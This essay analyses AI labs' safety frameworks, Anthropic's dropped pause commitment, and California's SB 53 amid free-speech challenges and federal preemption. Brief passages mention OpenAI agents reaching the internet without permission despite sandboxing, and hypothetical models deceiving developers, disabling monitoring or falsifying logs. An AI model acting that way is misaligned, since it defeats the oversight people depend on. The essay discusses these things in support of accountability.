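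### Anthropic's commitment to pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the central promise of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) with a new one in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping risk acceptable | A "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards | Recommendations for the whole industry, which "we cannot commit to following" alone |
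| If safeguards are not ready | Pause development and deployment | Delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| Security against theft by governments | Anthropic's own requirement for more capable models | A recommendation for the industry |
| Future safety goals | Broad standards for later models | A published roadmap of goals that are "not hard commitments" |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards when it adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Williams and Freund, researchers writing for the research organization GovAI, explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new version weakened the company's commitment to add stronger safeguards later.

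Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

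In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that it often could not tell from tests whether a model had reached a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It also doubted that it could meet the strictest requirements alone. A report by the research organization RAND had described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

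Anthropic could have kept the promise but defined the future safeguards so that they were easy to meet. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Weakening the promise this way would also have been much harder for outsiders to notice.

### What critics made of the change

Williams and Freund thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public commitment to pause would have attracted more scrutiny, perhaps including from regulators, than publishing a report that disclosed high risk. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own commitments without adopting the new reports. They argued that if the problem was a lack of collective action, Anthropic should have pressed harder for regulation. Still, they came to view the policy more favorably as they studied it, because they preferred an honest account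 of the company's limits to a promise it would not keep.

The Future of Life Institute was more critical of Anthropic's changes. In July 2026, its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* recommended that Anthropic reverse them.

According to Williams and Freund, some people also lost trust in Anthropic's other commitments and complained that the company had made the pledge look more binding than it was. Williams and Freund understood the skepticism but largely agreed with Anthropic's reasons for the change. They wrote that regaining that trust will depend on whether the company follows its new policy.

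Anthropic's argument about competition is plausible, but the company already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. A promise to pause matters most when pausing is hard, and Anthropic decided at just such a time that it could not keep its promise. In its defense, it had hoped that governments would have acted by then.

### Whether the law could have stopped it

In December 2025, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies' transparency practices "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later, it openly dropped its pause commitment. SB 53's amendment rule did not apply because Anthropic had designated a different document as its legal framework. If the rule had applied, Anthropic could have satisfied it by publishing the new text and its reasons for the change, which it did anyway.

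Someone who sued over the old promise would have to show that Anthropic never meant to keep it, or that it had always been weaker than it looked. The second argument has some support. The policy had made an exception since 2023 for an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless competitor. A footnote added in the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund think Anthropic still gave the impression that the commitment was binding, and failed to correct it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that readers could easily get that impression, although Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy.

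Under consumer-protection law, a footnote does not necessarily cure a misleading headline. But the plaintiff would still have to show that the difference between the two mattered to customers.

### Amendments that few people notice

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and working for a government. Anthropic reasoned that the relevant dangers depended little on employees stealing models. It made the change shortly before it had to meet the standard, as it first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model later that month.

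Also in May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 without meeting an earlier promise. Anthropic's version-history page did not highlight the change to that promise, but it linked to a marked-up PDF that showed it. A company that makes a material change to its SB 53 framework must now publish the new text and a justification "clearly and conspicuously", and a note in a linked PDF might not meet that requirement.

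Anthropic published five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. Not every amendment weakened it. In April, for example, the company let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of its directors, demand outside reviews of risk reports.

Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research several times. In version 2.2, the lower of two thresholds was a model able to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Version 3.0 had a single threshold, a model able to compress two years of past AI progress into one. Under the July version, a model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automation. The second condition is not met if AI does much of the work but the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic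 said the threshold was hard to define, which is believable, but each revision also affects when an outside review becomes compulsory.

### Separate documents for legal and voluntary promises

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements, and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Both cover chemical and biological weapons and the danger of models working against their developer. According to Anthropic, the framework also addresses cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear threats, and harmful manipulation, none of which has a threshold in the voluntary policy.

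OpenAI made a similar division in May 2026, with a Frontier Governance Framework "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements".

Kira Nolan's *OpenAI Mapped Its Safety Stack to the Law* reports that Google DeepMind had not published a separate compliance document by then. If its Frontier Safety Framework serves as its legal framework, Google could be fined for breaking any promise in it, including ambitious ones that a competitor would have put in a voluntary policy.

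METR recorded that Meta and xAI each had a framework before SB 53 took effect, and the Future of Life Institute reports that both have since updated theirs. It is less clear how either company separates its legal commitments from its voluntary ones. California's ability to fine Meta for breaking a commitment like "we will stop development" could depend on how Meta separates the two.

Developers have respectable reasons for keeping a voluntary safety policy separate from the legally binding one. Anthropic's voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" to mean something like a threat to human existence or a fundamental destabilization of global systems, whereas SB 53's definition starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries. A company may also be more willing to try an ambitious idea if it cannot be fined for failing. But Kira Nolan warns that a company could keep its ambitious language in the voluntary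 policy, which it can revise at will, and put only the legal minimum in the binding one.

### Which promises fall outside the duty to comply

Anthropic has promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, to commission outside reviews, to delay development when it has a clear lead, and not to stop former employees from raising safety concerns. SB 53's duty to comply covers these promises only if Anthropic's compliance framework repeats them, although the law's whistleblower rules partly overlap with the last one.

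The Attorney General could argue that a document can be a frontier AI framework whatever the developer calls it. The California Legislature defined the term as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Preparedness Framework both seem to fit that definition.

A developer would reply that SB 53 requires one framework covering ten listed topics, and that the developer has named the document that does so. A judge would probably accept this, because otherwise a company that volunteered a second set of promises would face more penalties than one that did the minimum. The Attorney General would have a better case if the legal document relied on the voluntary one. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for instance, refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for "additional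 detail" on how the company decides to deploy a model. A court might treat that appendix as part of the legal framework, or only as suggested reading.

Anthropic would probably violate SB 53 if it falsely claimed to have followed its voluntary policy, even though that policy is separate from the framework the law requires. SB 53 bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whether or not they concern that framework.

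### Promises that depend on competitors

In version 3.4, Anthropic commits to delaying development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model (one that crosses its threshold for automated research) and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make the same argument. It will then delay until its own safety matches theirs.

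Neither commitment applies if several companies are close together in the race and one of them is careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it fears. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it could briefly consider a pause and then decide against it.

These conditions would be hard to enforce even in a binding document. The Attorney General would need to show what Anthropic knew about its competitors' unreleased models and that Anthropic believed it was significantly ahead. A company that avoided learning about its competitors might never have the evidence that triggers its duty.

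OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But OpenAI had to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, so outsiders would at least know that the rule had changed.

### "May", "appropriate" and internal judgment

SB 53 requires developers to describe in their frameworks how they use outsiders to assess risks. OpenAI writes in its framework that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", and that this "may include" independent evaluators. It could release a model without consulting any outsider and still comply with those sentences. It also uses the word "appropriate" more than ten times in the framework.

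Many duties depend on the company's own decisions. OpenAI determines whether a model has reached a risk threshold through a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Anthropic must publish an analysis of certain unreleased models within 30 days of "determining" that they pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, so the deadline applies only if Anthropic makes that determination.

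Such wording makes it hard to prove that a company reached the wrong conclusion, but a court could still ask whether anyone made the judgment at all. If OpenAI's staff never met to consider the evidence, or chose a release date first and wrote the reasons afterward, the company would not have followed its own process. As with an opinion given to investors, the facts behind the judgment may be easier to challenge than the judgment itself.

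Loosely worded frameworks can also contain firm statements. In its list of protections against insiders, OpenAI writes, "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default," meaning that models run in isolated environments with limited outgoing connections. OpenAI published this on May 28, 2026, and in late May one of its teams had seen agents reaching the internet without permission. The state could argue that the sentence was misleading. OpenAI would answer that restrictions existed even though agents got past them, and that the sentence was about employees, not models trying to escape. But the Attorney General would at least have a specific claim to compare with the company's records.

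### Removing text before publication

SB 53 lets a developer redact the documents it must publish, including the framework. A developer could therefore publish a rule that it will not release a model that scores above a certain level on a test, but redact the level. It would still have to obey the rule, but only someone with the full text could tell whether it had.

The law sets tighter limits on redaction than Anthropic sets for its voluntary risk reports.

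| | Documents required by SB 53 | Anthropic's risk reports |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted reasons | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and compliance with other laws | An open-ended list that includes privacy and "other confidential business information" |
| How much the company may remove | Only what is "necessary" | Anthropic "will aim to minimize" redactions |
| What readers learn | The kind of information removed and why, as far as secrecy allows | That a redaction exists and, where possible, a brief reason |
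| Who keeps or sees the full text | The company keeps it for five years | At least 200 employees see it |

Until July 2026, Anthropic promised to show its full risk reports to all employees with regular clearance. It changed that commitment because some information was highly sensitive and the company was growing. The change is a sensible security measure, but it means fewer employees could notice if the public version was misleading.

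Anthropic must have an outside reviewer examine a report's redactions only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic's leaders or its trust judge that the redactions prevent readers from assessing the report's conclusions. In other cases, the trust can still request a review.

### Whether liability rewards silence

Critics of SB 53's ban on false statements worry that executives will protect their companies from fines by not discussing catastrophic risk in interviews and blog posts, where the law does not require them to say anything. That would be a loss, because the public may learn more from a worried executive speaking freely than from a framework approved by lawyers.

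Supporters can reply that a large developer still has to publish a framework on ten topics and summarize its risk assessments with each release. This limits what a developer can leave out of official documents, but not what it can leave out of interviews. It also sets a low minimum, because the developer chooses how much detail to give. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compares the law, SB 53, with ten principles of AI governance and finds only partial or vague alignment. It concludes that the law "merely provides disclosure of intent". That understates the duty to comply, but it fairly describes a framework with few specific promises. Companies may also fill the required topics with standard text, as they did with cybersecurity warnings to investors.

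The good-faith exception protects an executive who describes a model's dangers honestly and reasonably, which addresses much of the concern about interviews. But it does not excuse a company that breaks its framework, so the law gives developers more reason to reduce what they promise than to stop talking about risk.

Companies' actions so far fit this. After SB 53 took effect, Anthropic began publishing risk reports with much the same information that the law lets companies send to the state confidentially, as Williams and Freund point out. In the policy that introduced these reports, Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause. OpenAI has published more about its agents' failures since July, but its legal framework requires less of it than its voluntary one. Other pressures may explain both companies' choices, including competition and, for OpenAI, the attention that followed the Hugging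 Face break-in.

### Frameworks before and after SB 53

In December 2025, just before the law took effect, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+, and those of Meta and xAI a D+. By July 2026, all five companies had published fuller frameworks. But the Future of Life Institute said these had "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear rules on who makes decisions.

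SB 53 may not be the only reason for the added detail, since the companies were also preparing for European deadlines. A longer framework is also not necessarily more binding. A better test would be to compare the number of promises an outsider could check in each company's legal framework with the number in its 2025 framework. Stelling and colleagues' 65 criteria offer a starting point, but no one is known to have applied them to the new compliance documents.

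## Free-speech and federal limits on state disclosure laws

A developer that objects to SB 53's publication duties could also ask a federal court to strike them down. The First Amendment protects a company's right to stay silent as well as its right to speak, so a state that compels a company to describe its own safety practices has to justify the requirement. No developer appears to have challenged SB 53 on this ground, but xAI is challenging AB 2013, California's training-data law, and business groups have partly succeeded against the state's climate-disclosure laws. Congress could also override SB 53, and several proposals would at least limit what states can require.

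### Three tests for compelled speech

The result of a First Amendment case depends heavily on which test the judge applies. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests.

| Test | Where it applies | What the state must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Compelled speech that is not commercial | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The law fails |
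| *Central Hudson*, or intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | Uncertain |
| *Zauderer* | Commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | The law survives |

The most lenient test comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, told women injured by a contraceptive device that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission, reasoning that an advertiser has very little interest in withholding accurate facts about his own services.

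Judges disagree about how far *Zauderer* extends. Some would apply it only to laws that correct deceptive advertising, a position Sokhansanj and Arnold call a minority view. Others have used it to uphold cigarette warnings and labels showing where meat comes from.

### Limits on the lenient test

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court considered a California law that required some pregnancy clinics opposed to abortion to post a notice about free or low-cost abortions and other services available from the state. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice was about the state's services, not the clinics' own, and because abortion is not an "uncontroversial" topic. But it said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

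Lower courts have since held that scientific disagreement, like political disagreement, can make a disclosure controversial. They struck down requirements for cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the risk. A law requiring developers to warn customers of an AI catastrophe would probably fail for the same reason. SB 53 doesn't require that warning, since a developer may report that it found the risk to be low.

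The Ninth Circuit's 2024 ruling in *X Corp. v. Bonta* is a greater threat to SB 53. California had required social media companies to report how their terms of service dealt with hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. They also had to give statistics on the posts they flagged in each category, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*. The trial judge had upheld the law under *Zauderer*. The Ninth Circuit instead held that the reports were not commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement. But it suggested that a state could make a company publish its existing moderation policies.

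The same year, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit blocked a requirement that online businesses assess and report the risk of children seeing harmful content. California argued that it would keep the reports confidential. The court answered that the First Amendment can apply even when only the government reads what a company has to write.

### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data covering twelve topics, such as who owns the data and whether it includes personal information. xAI argued that this compelled its speech and forced it to reveal trade secrets. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued.

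Bernal found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between models. For example, a customer might want to know whether a developer had trained its model on medical data, and he saw "nothing political" in that. xAI claimed that the state wanted to root out bias and so influence its models' output, but Bernal found no support for this in the statute. He also rejected xAI's complaint that the law was too vague, at least on the evidence so far. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his order.

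California's victory was narrow. Bernal applied *Central Hudson* instead of *Zauderer*, and wrote that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning once the court had more evidence about whether the summaries help consumers. xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The Knight First Amendment Institute filed a brief supporting California, arguing that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products (*Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*).

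### The climate-disclosure ruling

On November 9, 2026, a divided Ninth Circuit panel ruled on two California climate laws in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. Business associations, including the American Farm Bureau Federation and the US Chamber of Commerce, had sued to block the laws, according to *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026). The panel treated three kinds of disclosure differently.

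| What the company must report | Test | Likely constitutional? |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from its own operations and the energy it buys | *Central Hudson* | Yes |
| Emissions by suppliers, customers and others in its value chain | Strict scrutiny | No |
| Financial risks to the company from climate change | Strict scrutiny | No |

The panel compared a company's own emissions figures to product warnings for investors, because high emissions may signal lower returns. It noted that the law did not require companies to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). It also credited studies in which such mandatory reporting reduced emissions by about 7% to 8%.

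The financial-risk reporting requirement failed because it would have made companies predict future legislation, lawsuits and reputational damage, and say how climate change should affect their strategy. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the panel saw these as value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject, made within a framework the state prescribed.

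The ruling is preliminary, and WilmerHale expects further review. If the trial judge decides that the rule on value-chain emissions cannot be separated from the rest of its statute, the requirement that companies report their own emissions could be struck down too. A judge who struck down part of SB 53 would also have to decide whether the rest of that law could stand without it.

### The duty to publish a framework

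SB 53 regulates both speech and conduct by requiring a developer to write, publish and follow a framework. Following a framework is mostly conduct, and governments often require safety plans, as when federal law makes many chemical plants write plans for preventing accidental releases. Even if a court struck down the publication requirement, it might still let California require a framework and fine a developer for breaking it. The Attorney General could subpoena the framework, but watchdogs could no longer compare it with system cards.

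California would defend requiring publication by comparing a framework to a company's report of its own emissions. The developer describes procedures for its own models, sets its own thresholds and does not have to agree that AI is dangerous. A hospital could also use the frameworks to choose between two models, which fits Bernal's reasoning about training data.

A developer would answer that the courts allowed those disclosures because they helped investors or customers, while the Legislature wrote SB 53 to inform the government and the public. Some required topics, such as the risks from models a company uses only internally, have little to do with a sale. A company that considers AI catastrophes science fiction could add that California is making it discuss a contested subject using the state's categories, as California tried to do with social media companies.

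California would probably win on most of the ten topics, because they concern how a company operates. Investors may well care whether a company can protect its model weights, even though the Legislature did not write the law for investors. The developer's argument is strongest on internal use, although a model that escapes during internal testing can also cost the company money.

### Summaries of risk assessments

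The requirement that large developers publish a summary with each new model is more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. A summary may include test results, such as a model succeeding in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, which are facts about a product. But it also covers the assessment of catastrophic risk, which requires predicting what people might do with the model. A developer challenging the requirement would compare the summaries to the climate-risk reports and to the children's risk assessments in *NetChoice*.

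California's best answer is that SB 53 makes the developer summarize assessments it carried out under its own framework, whereas the climate-risk law made companies answer the state's questions whether or not they had ever considered them. A developer would reply that the state required it to assess the risk, so the summary isn't a disclosure of existing work. California could also point to the health and safety warnings that the Supreme Court did not question in *NIFLA*, and argue that whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent is a technical question.

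A court might let California require a developer to disclose its test scores and how it obtained them, but not its opinion of the overall danger. The Attorney General could still act on the claims that are easiest to check.

The quarterly summaries of risk from internal use would be harder to defend as commercial speech, because the state keeps them confidential, so buyers cannot use them. The reports in *NetChoice* were also confidential, but that did not protect the reporting requirement. California would have to argue that the summaries are part of ordinary safety supervision, like the records an inspector may ask a factory to produce.

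### Incident reports

Incident reports are confidential too, but they should be safer from a free-speech challenge. They mostly state facts about past events. Companies must already report workplace deaths and aircraft accidents to the government, and a court would be reluctant to cast doubt on all such duties.

The difficult case is a report that a model deceived its developer, because the developer must make a judgment about the future: whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". California could reduce the problem by requiring a report whenever a model disables monitoring or falsifies a log, whether or not the developer thinks catastrophic risk has increased. The state would also learn about more incidents.

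### Why a ban on false statements is safer

The Supreme Court protects commercial speech mainly because buyers benefit from the information. They gain nothing from false or misleading claims, so a state can ban those claims without passing the rest of the *Central Hudson* test. A company can also avoid liability under such a ban by checking its claim or leaving it out, but it can't stay silent when a law requires it to publish.

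The state's burden of proof also differs. In the climate case, California argued that mandatory reports would prevent companies from misleading consumers about their environmental records. Morrison Foerster reports that the panel rejected this justification because the evidence did not show that companies discussing climate change routinely misled people. To punish a developer for a false statement, California would only have to prove its case about that statement, not show that the whole industry misleads people.

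SB 53's ban has a weakness because it also covers statements that may not be commercial. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals. The justices in the majority distinguished such lies from fraud, in which the speaker gains something by deceiving people.

Suppose a chief executive writes in a newspaper essay against regulation that no AI model could help anyone make a nerve agent, even though her company's tests show otherwise. If she wrote it to promote the company's models, a California court could treat it as commercial speech under *Kasky v. Nike*, a 2002 state supreme court ruling. If the court saw it as political argument, a penalty for a careless false statement would be constitutionally doubtful. A public official who sues a critic for defamation, for instance, must prove that the critic knew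 the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The Attorney General would therefore have the strongest cases against sales claims and deliberate lies.

The ban is also less effective without the duty to publish. If a court struck down that duty but upheld the ban, a developer could take its framework offline and stop commenting on its tests. The Attorney General could then sue only over statements the developer still chose to make.

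New York's and Illinois's laws raise the same questions, but federal courts there do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, has since 2001 applied *Zauderer* to laws with purposes other than preventing deception, beginning with a case in which it upheld Vermont's labeling requirement for products containing mercury. New York might therefore be able to keep a disclosure requirement even if courts strike down a similar one in California.

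### The executive order and its litigation task force

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law if Congress says so or if the two conflict. A president cannot preempt state law by executive order alone. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to act against state AI laws that he considered burdensome. It required the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge such laws in court. It also required the Commerce Department to identify the laws, including any that might compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband funding.

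The task force does not appear to have sued over SB 53. It could argue that the law unconstitutionally compels speech or burdens interstate commerce. The commerce argument became harder in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. SB 53 also does not favor local companies over outsiders, and several of the largest developers are based in California.

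Trump's order also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI that would override conflicting state laws. The commission regulates telephone and broadcasting companies, and Congress probably did not give it the authority to set such a standard.

### What Congress might put in its place

In March 2026, the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". The framework would bar states from regulating AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States could still enforce general laws that prevent fraud and protect consumers and children. SB 53 would probably be preempted because it regulates developers, although California could argue that the law's ban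 on false statements is a law against fraud.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would preempt state laws for three years, override AB 2013, and move state rules on frontier safety into federal law. DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that it could preempt all three state frontier laws. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but opposed passing it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

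In July, Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced the FRONTIER Act. Its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows SB 53's, with the same thresholds for casualties and damage (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders restricting a dangerous model. A developer that violated an order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026), and a willful violation would be a crime.

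According to the same summary, the act bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers over catastrophic risk. PolicyRisk, a website that analyzes bills, lists the areas covered as risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. If "new" refers to when a state passes a law, SB 53 would remain in force, but California could not add the duties in AB 1. A developer might argue instead that any duty beyond the federal ones is new. The Illinois audit requirement would probably be disputed, because the state has enacted it but the audits do not start until 2028.

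Senate negotiators were working on a different bill in September. According to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A duty of care concerns how a company behaves, so it would not necessarily require the company to publish anything.

None of these proposals has become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that no AI bill had reached the House floor by September 17. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records only the act's introduction and referral to two committees. Both House bills will lapse if they don't pass before the new Congress begins in January.

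### Which rules on deception would survive

The FRONTIER Act would come closest to replacing SB 53's disclosure duties, because it combines federal transparency rules with outside evaluation and incident reporting. A federal duty to publish would not automatically replace the state ban on false statements. If Congress preempted that ban without enacting its own, the FTC could still sue over claims that deceive consumers, and prosecutors could still use section 1001 against deliberate lies to the Commerce Department. But a careless false statement that mattered to the public but not to consumers might go unpunished.

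Both the FRONTIER Act, as PolicyRisk describes it, and the White House framework would allow states to keep general laws that do not single out AI developers. California could therefore keep using its Unfair Competition Law and False Advertising Law, and Florida could keep using its Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. Federal securities law would not change, since preemption affects only state law.

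If Congress preempted SB 53, California's lawsuit against OpenAI would probably survive as a deception case, but the state could no longer use a violation of SB 53 to prove an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI could also object that the injunction the state wants would regulate AI development, even under a general law, because it would require the company to redesign its test environments. The state could answer that Congress had preserved the general law and its usual remedies. Congress could prevent that dispute by specifying in the bill whether a state court may order changes to how a company builds and tests its models.
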